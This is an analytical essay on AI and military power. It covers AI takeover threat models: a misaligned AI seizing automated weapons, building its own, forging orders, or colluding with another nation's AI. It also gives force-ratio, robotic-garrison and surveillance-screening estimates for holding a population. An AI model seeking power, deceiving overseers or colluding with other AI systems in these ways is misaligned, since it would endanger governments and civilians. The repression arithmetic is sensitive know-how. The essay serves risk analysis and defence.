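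OpenAI's agreement forbids using its technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* argues that this limit is weak because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's definition, an AI system could propose targets for hundreds of drones without directing an autonomous weapon, as long as a person approved each target. Google's agreement is similar. Fudan University cites press reports that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the AI should not be used in autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision. Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

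A developer that can refuse is one more party that might stop an operation. The Pentagon got around one developer's refusal by changing suppliers, which it could do because other companies had models almost as good. Such a refusal is therefore a weak check on a government, but a company that could shut down a country's army would pose a different danger.

The dispute also showed how quickly an army can come to depend on a model. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched the attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them. No large organisation can replace its software that quickly, but the Pentagon had evidently built the model into work that it was unwilling to interrupt on the first day of a war.

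### The case against a takeover by force

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that armies are far too large, slow and physical for AI to seize. He writes from experience as a company commander with attack helicopters and drones. He disputes the scenario in which a swarm of AI agents escapes control, takes over an AI company and its future systems, and then seizes the armies that depend on those systems. He names Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, among those who have described versions of this scenario. He also links to Khursheed's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the view.

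Steckler says such a takeover would require an AI that seeks power, is physically able to defeat or deter armies, and faces people careless enough to let it. The AI could then try any of three routes or a combination of them.

- It could seize weapons that armies already own. In the most common version, it takes over the drones and other AI-enabled systems that an army has built and handed control of to AI.
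- It could build its own weapons, in its own automated factories, in ones it has taken over, or by persuading people to make them.
- It could get armies to stand down, by threatening or persuading the leaders who give the orders, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dares to fight.

Steckler's strongest evidence concerns the first route. The US military has over two million troops, around 750 bases abroad and thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. People operate this equipment, guard it and mostly keep it off the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones wouldn't help the agents much either. Most have pilots and use narrow AI, and crews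 still have to switch on the small ones by hand and load the larger ones onto catapults.

An AI would therefore have to wait for the military to replace much of this equipment, and past examples suggest that this would take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler grants that an AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that the chance of overcoming all of them is small.

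That reasoning applies within a route, where every step has to succeed, but not across routes, because an AI needs only one of them. Suppose each route has three steps, and each step has a 40% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration. One route then succeeds with a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that at least one of three independent routes succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.064)³, or about 18%. If the same defence, such as soldiers who refuse suspicious orders, tends to block all three, the total falls towards 6.4%. These figures assume an AI that wants power and tries to take it, which may itself be unlikely.

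In *Could a company overpower nations* (Planned Obsolescence), Cotra expects dependence on AI to come from defence. She argues that governments will need AI to find the software flaws that other AI can exploit, filter AI-made propaganda and stop assassinations by drone, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Eventually every army would depend wholly on AI to protect it from everyone else's. She gives no date for this, and Steckler's examples are mostly about how slowly armies change, so they could both be right if the change takes 20 years. They would disagree about what happens if AI progress makes the change much faster.

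### How fast armies change, and how much is enough

Steckler's examples of horses and floppy disks show armies that were slow to give up something familiar when they were at peace or had no urgent need to change. Armies fighting for survival have moved faster. Russia and Ukraine turned hobby drones into a main weapon within a few years, and Russia tested autonomous models over a city during the war. Software spreads even faster because an army can install it without building a new aircraft. Maven was used in a major war to produce hundreds of strike coordinates a day. But most of the fast change has been in drones and planning tools, while the tanks, ships and bases on Steckler's list have changed much less.

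An army can also add drones without retiring any tanks. How soon automation becomes dangerous depends on what share of the force a plotter or an AI would need. Suppose equipment lasts 30 years and an army replaces an equal share each year, always with automated models. A tenth of the force would be automated after three years and half after fifteen. Estimates using these two thresholds would therefore differ by twelve years, even if everyone agreed about the speed of procurement.

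Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside, so they suggest a low threshold only where other soldiers would do the same. A colonel who stands aside for a general can expect to keep his job and probably his life. An AI that openly attacked its own government would have trouble offering soldiers the same, so many more of them would probably fight it. Steckler's point about the two million troops is therefore a better argument against an AI takeover than against a coup by a president, whom those troops already have a duty to obey.

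An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide behind a human. It could forge orders, or support an ambitious politician who believed he was in charge. This is close to Steckler's third route. The Chinese ship incident is the closest thing to evidence for it, although the chatbot there was wrong and had no plan. Forged orders also have limits, because soldiers ordered to arrest their own legislature are likely to call someone to check the order.

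Not all of the two million would matter equally, either, since the total includes clerks and mechanics, and many of the troops are far from Washington. Even a helicopter that no hacker can switch off needs fuel, spare parts and orders. Moffett notes that the US military already uses AI to support supply chains and schedule vehicle maintenance. An AI in control of those systems could leave some units without fuel or send them contradictory instructions. Units keep stocks and can go back to radios and paper, so this might give an attacker only days or weeks. That could be enough time for a coup in one city, but far too little to defeat the whole army.

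### Dependence on the same software

Buying from several developers may protect an army less than it seems to. Cotra points out that AI companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems might develop similar faults. In her most extreme case, the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned and cooperate to remove both governments. They could do this without sharing a goal, but they would need to communicate undetected and trust each other to keep the bargain.

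A single dominant supplier would be a simpler danger. Cotra writes that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The army might then have to buy from the leader because nothing else could defend it. Cotra writes that if that company's models obeyed its chief executive over the chain of command, the result would be like a government run by foreign double agents. The Pentagon's quick move from Anthropic to OpenAI suggests that it had not become dependent on a single supplier by 2026, at least for the work those models did.

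Most weapons are too simple to be corrupted in this way, which offers some protection. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone could recognise objects and follow terrain, but it could not form a secret plan or receive one after launch. That protection will weaken if armies put general-purpose models aboard weapons or connect them to a headquarters system that runs one. They have reason to, because a more capable drone can do more after losing contact with its operator.

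Civilian robots could add to the danger. RAND, an American research institute, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The warning concerns agile, dexterous robots with powerful onboard computers, combined with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Household robots would make poor soldiers, but they could carry weapons or block roads, and no army would have to buy them. RAND also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks companies could reduce the risk by properly applying existing security practices. The risk depends largely on whether one maker sells a large share of the robots and can update all of them remotely.

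### What AI-run industry could build

An AI that built its own weapons would not have to wait for any army to automate. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to vast amounts of superintelligent labour (AI that far surpasses people) could quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* claims more broadly that AI systems could kill, enslave or contain everyone, even if the whole world fought them together. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Lawfare, compare humanity's chances with those of an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army.

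A modern army beats cavalry because it already has guns and an industry to supply them, but someone from 2026 who arrived in 1825 with only the blueprints would have to start by building steel mills. Kaveh (2026), a physicist, raises this objection to AI takeover scenarios in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He argues that they treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player always finds a way to win. In his view, moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time however intelligent the planner, and secretly preparing a worldwide attack would be logistically impossible. In one scenario he criticises, a superintelligent system kills all humans by 2030 because they get in the way of its plan to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

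Much of this disagreement depends on how fast robots could build more robots. Growing from 10,000 armed robots to two million, about the number of US troops, takes log₂(200), or 7.6, doublings. That would take nearly eight years if factories doubled the stock every year, giving people plenty of time to notice, but less than two years if they doubled it every three months. No industry is run by AI from mine to assembly line, so nobody has measured how fast one could double. Kaveh's argument is strong against a build-up that takes weeks, but weaker against one that takes several years with the consent of governments that want the robots for growth or defence, since such a build-up would not need to be secret.

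### Signs that the threshold is near

A national total of autonomous weapons would be a poor measure of whether enough of the force is automated, because the official definition covers the Phalanx gun but not planning software. The changes below would be better indicators, because each removes a current obstacle to a takeover or a coup.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | A change that would bring the threshold nearer |
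|---|---|---|
| AI aboard weapons | Mostly narrow software that holds a course or recognises a target | General-purpose models that can plan, aboard weapons or in direct command of them |
| Launching and rearming | Crews power up, load and launch most drones | Machines launch, refuel, rearm and repair other machines |
| Equipment that people can use alone | Large stocks, mostly off the internet | The army retires them or stops training people to use them |
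| Choice of AI supplier | The Pentagon replaced one developer with another | Only one company's models can do the work |
| Units near the capital | People guard it and can refuse orders | Automated units outnumber the troops who could reach it within a day |
| Factories | People work throughout the supply chain | AI-run plants can make weapons or capable robots in large numbers with few workers |

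Units near the capital deserve attention out of proportion to their size. A country could keep 95% of its army human and still be vulnerable to a coup if the other 5% were the drones around the presidential palace and the legislature. A human plotter might need little more than control of those drones, while an AI acting openly would probably also need several of the other changes.

An army could measure its dependence on one supplier's software by switching it off without warning for a week during an exercise and seeing whether units still received orders, found fuel and told real targets from false ones. If they did, the human part of the force would have a good chance of opposing an automated part that had changed sides. If brigades came to a halt on the second day, the army's two million soldiers and its helicopters would offer much less protection than Steckler's figures imply.

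## Estimating the force needed to hold a defeated population

Military planners usually size an occupation by its force ratio, which is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in the territory they hold. They count inhabitants rather than guerrillas because most of a garrison guards markets, bridges and town halls, and that work grows with the population, however few people are fighting. Quinlivan, who then ran RAND's research centre for the US Army, set out this reasoning in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995).

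The two most relevant of Quinlivan's cases both had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people. In 1952 Britain was fighting guerrillas in Malaya with about 40,000 regular soldiers, 29,800 police and 41,300 special constables, for a population of about 5.5 million. Northern Ireland had 32,000 soldiers and police for 1.6 million people. Quinlivan did not propose 20 per 1,000 as a rule for hard cases, though planners often quote it as one and credit him with it. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and thought that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

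The table applies some of his ratios to a country of 10 million people and to the whole world.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 10 million people | Same ratio for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 22,000 | 18 million |
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 | 23,000 | 18 million |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 | 46 million |
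| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 | 53 million |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 200,000 | 160 million |

At the highest ratio, holding the world would take 160 million soldiers and police, or 80 times the US military's two million troops. The general who conquered the island of two million people would need 40,000, more than four times the army he defeated. The ratio in the bottom row is about nine times the one in the top row, and much of that gap reflects how many people were still resisting. The Constabulary only had to keep public order and control the black market among Germans who had largely stopped fighting. Any estimate of the force needed therefore depends on a guess about how the defeated will behave.

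These figures cover only the people in place at one time, and soldiers who go home must be replaced. If a fraction *f* of an army is deployed on tours of *t* months, each soldier gets *t* × (1/*f* − 1) months between tours. With six-month tours, that is 24 months if a fifth of the army is away and 12 months if a third is. At those rates, a country that wants to keep 200,000 soldiers abroad indefinitely needs an army of 600,000 to a million. Quinlivan feared that more frequent tours would drive professional soldiers out of the army, and concluded that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise.

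Conquerors have often recruited locally to get the numbers they needed. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two-thirds of the full-time force. A ruler who relies on local recruits needs them to be willing to keep serving.

### Whether there is a threshold

The US Army and Marine Corps' 2006 field manual gave 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as a minimum. McGrath found that this figure rested on questionable assumptions, and calculated an average from seven operations generally regarded as successes. His average is a useful description of what winners did, but it can't show how much the troops contributed, because it leaves out armies that deployed just as many and lost. The United States in Vietnam and Britain in Aden both lost with more troops per inhabitant than Britain had when it won in Malaya.

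A better test includes failed campaigns as well as successful ones. Kneece's *Force Sizing For Stability Operations* summarised one that the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out for the Pentagon. It covered 41 counterinsurgency campaigns and estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75% at 40. Kneece took this as support for a minimum of 20. But the study used a logistic regression, a statistical model whose whole curve can be calculated from those two estimates. The estimated chance of success rises smoothly, from about 43% at 10 per 1,000 to 55% at 20 and 83% at 50, with no jump at 20. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) also questions whether any fixed threshold exists.

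Researchers have reached different answers partly because they measured different things. Kneece's team divided the number of troops by the population of the area where the fighting took place, while most others used the population of the whole country. Suppose 200,000 troops are in a country of 10 million, but all the fighting is in a region of 2.5 million. The usual method gives 20 troops per 1,000 residents, and Kneece's gives 80. His team also counted a campaign as a success if the government's side was not defeated militarily, even if the war was indecisive. That standard is generous for judging an American intervention, but it may be the right one for a dictator who only wants to stay in power.

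The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a British government study that compared troops with insurgents instead. The study analysed 34 conflicts since the First World War and found only a weak relationship between that ratio and success. Ten troops for every insurgent gave a 47% chance of success, and a hundred gave 77%. With 300 saboteurs in the island's hills, those ratios would mean 3,000 and 30,000 troops. The second number is fairly close to the 40,000 that the population rule gives, but to calculate it the general must know how many saboteurs there are, which is the figure he is least likely to know.

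This evidence suggests that more troops improve the odds of holding a population, but there is no threshold above which control is safe, and even a very dense garrison can fail. For a population of 10 million that resists, 200,000 troops is a reasonable estimate only to within an order of magnitude.

### The upkeep of a robotic garrison

No army is publicly known to have tried to garrison a hostile population with robots, so any estimate of the robots' upkeep depends on assumptions. The comparison still shows where the savings would come from.

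If the 200,000 soldiers work 12-hour shifts, 100,000 are on duty at any moment. A ground robot that runs for four hours, charges for two and spends a tenth of its life in a workshop is available 60% of the time (4/6 × 0.9). Replacing each soldier on duty with a robot therefore takes about 167,000 robots, only 17% fewer than the number of soldiers. The larger saving is in the forces kept at home. Because soldiers rotate, the human garrison needs an army of at least 600,000 behind it, while robots can stay until they wear out.

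The robots would wear out, though. If the victor loses a fifth of them each year to breakdowns, weather and sabotage, a factory has to deliver about 33,000 replacements a year, or 90 a day. If one technician can look after 20 robots, the garrison needs about 8,300 technicians. They could refuse to work, as the soldiers could, but the victor would have far fewer people to watch, pay or frighten. If each robot drew 500 watts on average, they would together use about 83 megawatts, the output of a small power station. For 8 billion people, the same assumptions give 133 million robots, 27 million replacements a year and 6.7 million technicians. A human ruler could probably hire the technicians. To do without people, an AI would first have to build machines that repair other machines.

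Electricity may cost little in total, but it has to reach thousands of charging points. Resisters who couldn't beat an armed robot might still cut its power cable, so the victor would have to guard the cables as well as the population. Spare parts would be similarly vulnerable if they came by sea through one port. The victor could shorten these supply lines by using the local grid and local mechanics, but that would give the defeated some control over the machines that guard them.

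Robots don't desert, but those that share software can all stop working at the same time. A careful victor would keep a reserve of some other type, which increases the total force needed.

If the robots were cheap enough, the victor could go well above 20 per 1,000 residents, as about half of the 41 campaigns in Kneece's data did. On Kneece's curve, going from 20 to 50 would raise the chance of success from 55% to 83%. This estimate assumes that a robot is as effective as a soldier in an occupation, and the history of armies that replaced soldiers with vehicles gives some reason to doubt that.

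### Why armies with more vehicles did worse

Governments used to beat guerrillas most of the time and no longer do. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) assembled data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 to find out why. Each war had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas. The great powers won nearly 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%. The study counted a war as a government win only if the government destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without political concessions. It counted a negotiated compromise as a draw, so some of the decline reflects compromises rather than government defeats.

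Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation, the replacement of soldiers on foot with tanks, trucks and aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies took their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, so they had to know which village had grain, who ran it and who hated whom. Railways began to reduce this dependence in the 1870s by bringing supplies from further away, and armies that used them did somewhat worse than armies that didn't. A modern armoured force can't get fuel and spare parts from a village, so it brings them from home. Its soldiers live on large bases and see the country from inside their vehicles.

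Such a force struggles to tell insurgents from civilians. If soldiers don't know who planted a bomb, they may do nothing and leave the bomber free, or they may arrest every man on the street. Mass arrests teach people that staying out of trouble won't protect them, which makes joining the insurgents look safer.

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by dividing the number of soldiers in a state's military by its number of armoured vehicles, including tanks, troop carriers, scout cars and self-propelled guns. They used figures from the year before each war so that the fighting could not affect them. They sorted 167 wars after 1917 into four bands, from the least mechanised armies, with more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, to the most mechanised, with between 11 and 108. The expected probability of victory was 50% lower in the most mechanised band than in the least, after allowing for outside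 support for the rebels, foreign occupation, terrain and several other factors. The margin of error is very wide, from 7% lower to 89% lower, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The pattern held among wars within the same decade, which makes a general change in the world a less likely explanation. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. The helicopter comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments may have sent helicopters to wars they were already losing.

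A comparison of two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004 shows the proposed mechanism more closely. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers, and mostly patrolled in vehicles to display its strength. The 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, for 20,000 soldiers. It made between 200 and 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot, and gave out the number of an anonymous tip line. Tips from local people to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week by January 2004.

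The 101st arrested an average of 11 people a day, and the 4th arrested 33. An army inspector found that soldiers of the 4th were "grabbing whole villages", and a defence official estimated that 80% of the prisoners taken by the 4th's artillery brigade had merely been in the wrong place. The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, while the 4th faced the highest known rate of any US Army division in Iraq. In Sharqat, a small city where a river separated the two divisions' areas, the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over all of it. But foot patrols put the 101st's soldiers at greater risk, and it lost 84 during its tour, compared with 34 for the 4th.

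The 101st did better than the 4th even though its force ratio was lower, apparently because it knew more. The 101st was responsible for 6.4 million people and had about 3 soldiers per 1,000, not counting allied and Iraqi forces. The 4th was responsible for 3.4 million people and had about 5 soldiers per 1,000.

The two divisions' areas differed in ways that weaken the comparison. The 4th had Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, while the 101st had 70,000 Kurdish fighters, who were bitterly divided among themselves. One of the two researchers had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and many of the internal documents came from the 101st. Lyall and Wilson themselves call the case study suggestive.

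### The objections

Paul MacDonald, a political scientist who studies imperial conquest, attributes the nineteenth-century victories to the conditions of colonial rule. Empires had local allies and often fought divided enemies, so it may have mattered little whether their troops marched or drove. Part of Lyall and Wilson's data fits this explanation. Being a foreign occupier made no measurable difference to a government's chances before 1918, but was associated with a 59% fall in the expected probability of victory afterwards. The spread of nationalism and the end of empire probably account for a good part of the drop from 81% to 40%.

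MacDonald's objection is weaker against the comparison among armies after 1917, because they all fought within the same century. That comparison is also the one that matters for robots, and other critics have challenged it directly. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, notes that Smith and Toronto reject the link between mechanisation and defeat outright, while other work qualifies the link or finds that mechanised armies fight longer civil wars.

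Mehrl also tested how mechanisation affects the killing of civilians. If armoured forces can't tell rebels from bystanders, they should kill more bystanders. If armour mainly makes an army stronger, people should side with the likely winner, and the army should have less need to terrorise them. He examined deliberate killings of civilians in civil wars from 1989 to 2016, measuring mechanisation by the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers. More mechanised governments did not kill clearly more or clearly fewer civilians. The rebels they faced killed an estimated 190 to 590 more civilians a year when mechanisation rose from zero to a high level. Mehrl argues that a government gains fighting power but loses information, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. In his account, the rebels face only a stronger enemy, so they turn to coercing the villagers who used to help them.

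This is a difficulty for Lyall and Wilson, though a smaller one than it first appears. Mehrl measured killings, not who won. His estimate for governments is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. And because he compared each conflict with itself over time, he relied on changes in mechanisation during a war, which are usually slow and small. His most awkward finding for them is a secondary one, that mechanisation had no clear effect on the number of civilians killed for each rebel killed in combat, a crude measure of how well an army tells civilians from rebels.

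On balance, the evidence supports the claim that vehicles can cut an army off from the people around it, and that this sometimes causes it to lose the war. But many mechanised armies have beaten insurgents, as Lyall and Wilson acknowledge, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that armies that rely on machines lose occupations.

### Whether small robots would have the same problem

A tank isolates its crew because it is large, armoured and tied to roads. A robot the size of a dog, with cameras and microphones, would have no crew to protect and could stand on a street corner all year. A rich victor could put one on every corner. The result from 1918 to 2005 carries over to such a force if and only if a garrison with fewer people on the street still learns less about the population.

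Robots could gather some kinds of local knowledge more easily than others. An American captain told Lyall and Wilson that his soldiers, by living in their sector of an Iraqi city, had learned its sniper positions, short cuts, abandoned buildings and manhole covers, and had come to know the shopkeepers, chiefs and imams. Robots could map the physical features in a week and notice when a manhole cover had moved. They could also easily record a chief's face, but finding out that he secretly despises his cousin in the resistance usually takes a conversation. Digital surveillance might reveal some of this social knowledge.

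When saboteurs are rare, even accurate surveillance can flag far more bystanders than saboteurs. Suppose the general's robots judge all two million of the island's inhabitants and are right about 99% of saboteurs and 99% of bystanders. They correctly flag 297 of the 300 saboteurs, but they also flag about 20,000 innocent people, or 67 for each saboteur. Arresting them all would repeat the 4th Division's mistake on a larger scale. If the robots were right about 99.99% of bystanders, they would wrongly flag only about 200. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter far more than extra robots, which would only apply the same judgment in more places. Tips from people who know the saboteurs help because they shrink the group the robots have to judge.

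Whether people would tip off a robotic garrison is hard to predict. A machine could answer the 101st's telephone tip line, and callers might even prefer it to an officer who could recognise their voices. But Iraqis gave information partly because soldiers who walked the streets were willing to share their risks. A robot takes no such risk, and its owner can quickly replace it. Informers most need protection from revenge, though, and a machine that guards the door every night may provide that better than a patrol that passes twice a day. A machine also need not rotate out. Officers of the 101st noticed that tips dried up as their tour ended, because people did not yet trust the division that would replace them.

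Robots could also undermine the last step in Lyall and Wilson's argument, that punishing innocent people strengthens the resistance. Punishment drives people to the insurgents only while the insurgents can offer them somewhere safer. In a city with a robot on every corner, the insurgents might have no such place to offer, and people would then stay at home even though they hated the garrison as much as before.

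A victor could also stop trying to distinguish insurgents from civilians. Lyall and Wilson suggest that states frustrated by entrenched insurgencies have turned to mass killing of civilians to get around this problem. Such campaigns have needed many soldiers willing to carry them out, whereas a robotic garrison could do so on the order of a ruler or an AI.

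## Judging how far surveillance can replace soldiers and informers

Cameras, phone records and software now do some of the work that patrols and informers once did to find resisters, so a ruler depends on fewer people.

### From data to arrest

Before surveillance can stop a resister, people or machines must collect data, link it to a named person, predict who will resist, and act on the prediction. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system begun in 1998, carries out these steps. Scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports read identity cards. A database of residents' photographs, addresses and households links each card to a person. Another database lists people who might threaten social stability. If a listed petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system automatically alerts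 the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

Machines do nearly all the collecting and linking in this example, but people still make the arrest. Facial recognition has since let police link records to people who show no card. One Chinese police department signed a contract in August 2018 for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. AI could change prediction the most, because software can compare the movements, purchases and messages of millions of people, which no police force has the staff to read.

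Some punishments need few officers. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela gave officials a searchable list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and the listed voters' earnings later fell by 5%. A government that controls digital payments could fully automate this kind of punishment by freezing accounts or cancelling tickets. But it would still need people or machines to pursue a saboteur who hides in the hills and has no bank account.

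### The Stasi as a measure

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used people for all four steps. Its staff opened letters, listened to telephone calls and secretly searched homes, while informers reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. BStU, the agency set up to keep the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the same number of informers for 1989. In a country of 16 million, that makes 5.7 employees and 11.8 informers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 17.5 altogether. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses lower figures for the 1980s, which come to about 13 per 1,000.

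The higher figure is close to the 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in Malaya and Northern Ireland, but the informers kept their ordinary jobs. If each informer worked four hours a week for the Stasi, an invented figure, all 189,000 did the work of about 19,000 full-time employees, and the total would fall to about 7 per 1,000. East Germany also had ordinary police and an army, so the Stasi figures count the people used to watch the population but not everyone used to control it.

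Software could replace the staff who read letters and listened to calls more easily than it could replace the informers. An informer could report what a colleague had said over dinner. Many such conversations now pass through phones, where software can search them, but people who know this can leave their phones at home.

Informers also did lasting damage to the society they watched. Lichter and his co-authors compared counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, because each district office chose its own surveillance strategy. Long after reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted strangers less and earned less. A one-standard-deviation increase in informer density lowered monthly income by 84 euros. A ruler who wants tax revenue therefore has an economic reason to prefer cameras, if cameras damage trust less.

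There is some evidence that people object less to digital surveillance than to surveillance by people. Xu later found that both deterred political participation, according to a summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Xu expects digital surveillance to expand quickly because it is unintrusive and so meets little resistance.

The Stasi's many informers did not save the East German government. Protesters occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on December 4, 1989, and stormed its Berlin headquarters on January 15, 1990. The Stasi had detailed files on the opposition, but it could not stop a crowd without people willing to use force. An automated force might have made those people unnecessary, so surveillance and autonomous weapons are more dangerous together than either is alone.

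### Fewer patrols, more arrests

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. The agencies buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A direct comparison would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most AI might also have the most protests even if the AI reduced unrest.

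The researchers got around this problem by using the weather, which the police do not control and which affects how likely people are to protest, especially when protests are happening elsewhere in China. They found that weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half. High-resolution cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, which makes it less likely that well-run places just had both more technology and fewer protests.

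The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. About three-quarters of the recorded events were demands or threats, such as threatened boycotts, rather than protests. A tool that discourages such events may do much less against an armed underground. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The same data give some direct evidence of machines replacing people. Police departments that had bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Other governments may be able to buy the resulting technology, because firms with contracts from places with recent unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

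Xu found that the Golden Shield, by contrast, increased spending. The ministry introduced the system in stages, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not yet have it. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4% to 12% more in counties that had completed the first phase. The second phase added street cameras, and political detentions almost doubled in the pilot counties relative to the others. That was only about 0.1 extra detentions per county per year, against an average of 0.13, and the counts came from human rights groups' lists, which miss some prisoners.

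Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its determined opponents from the mildly discontented has to buy off everyone with public services, but once it can find the determined ones, arresting them is cheaper. The resulting shortfall in spending on welfare and other services was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the cost of the arrests cannot explain all of it.

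The findings of lower police hiring and higher security spending may be compatible, since the two studies cover different years and technologies, and Xu's spending figures include courts. Software may take over the work of watching people while giving the police more suspects to arrest. If so, surveillance reduces the need for patrols and informers well before it reduces the need for people who make arrests.

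### Watching from the air

The American drone programme in Pakistan combined watching and killing. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) studied it using records of where and when attacks took place and details of American and Pakistani cooperation. The affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme. Mir and Moore associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

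The strikes killed too few people and did too little damage to explain the whole drop. Insurgents who feared becoming targets moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less. Surveillance can therefore weaken a group even when it misses most members, because members in hiding struggle to organise.

People still operated the drones and chose the targets, and Pakistan's cooperation helped, so the programme is not an example of automated control. Other researchers disagree about its wider effects. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes mixed evidence on whether strikes reduce militants' ability to operate, or only disperse the violence and increase public support for the militants. It also cites independent estimates that American drone strikes have killed at least hundreds of civilians since 2001. The United States was also not trying to govern the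 area, which would have required more than reducing attacks.

### Screening ten million people

Suppose 1,000 resisters live among 10 million people, and a program flags 99% of the resisters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 resisters and about 100,000 innocent people, or about 100 innocent people for each resister.

Further checks can shorten the list. A second check might compare a suspect's phone records with camera footage, and for a third, an officer might ask questions. The table assumes that each check is as accurate as the first, and the last column also assumes that a tenth of the innocent people look guilty on every check, for example because they drive taxis that resisters often use.

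| Checks passed | Resisters still on the list | Innocent people, if errors are independent | Innocent people, if a tenth of errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 10,900 |
| Three | 970 | 10 | 10,000 |

More checks help a lot if they rely on different evidence, but otherwise they soon stop helping. For example, three programs using the same phone data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

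At four hours per person, checking the 101,000 flagged people would occupy about 200 officers for a year. Screening the population every month would take about 2,400 officers, still a small fraction of the Stasi's staff, although East Germany had less than twice the population. Monthly screening would also flag about 1.1 million innocent people at least once in a year, if each month's errors were independent.

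A ruler who is indifferent to innocent victims could skip the checks and detain everyone on the first list. He would catch 990 of the 1,000 resisters by locking up about 1% of the population. He would need prisons and guards, and would lose the prisoners' work, but those may be the only drawbacks he cares about. The arrests could still deter resistance even though nearly all the prisoners would be innocent, because resisters would face a 99% chance of arrest and everyone else only a 1% chance. Not resisting gave people much less protection during the mass arrests in Iraq.

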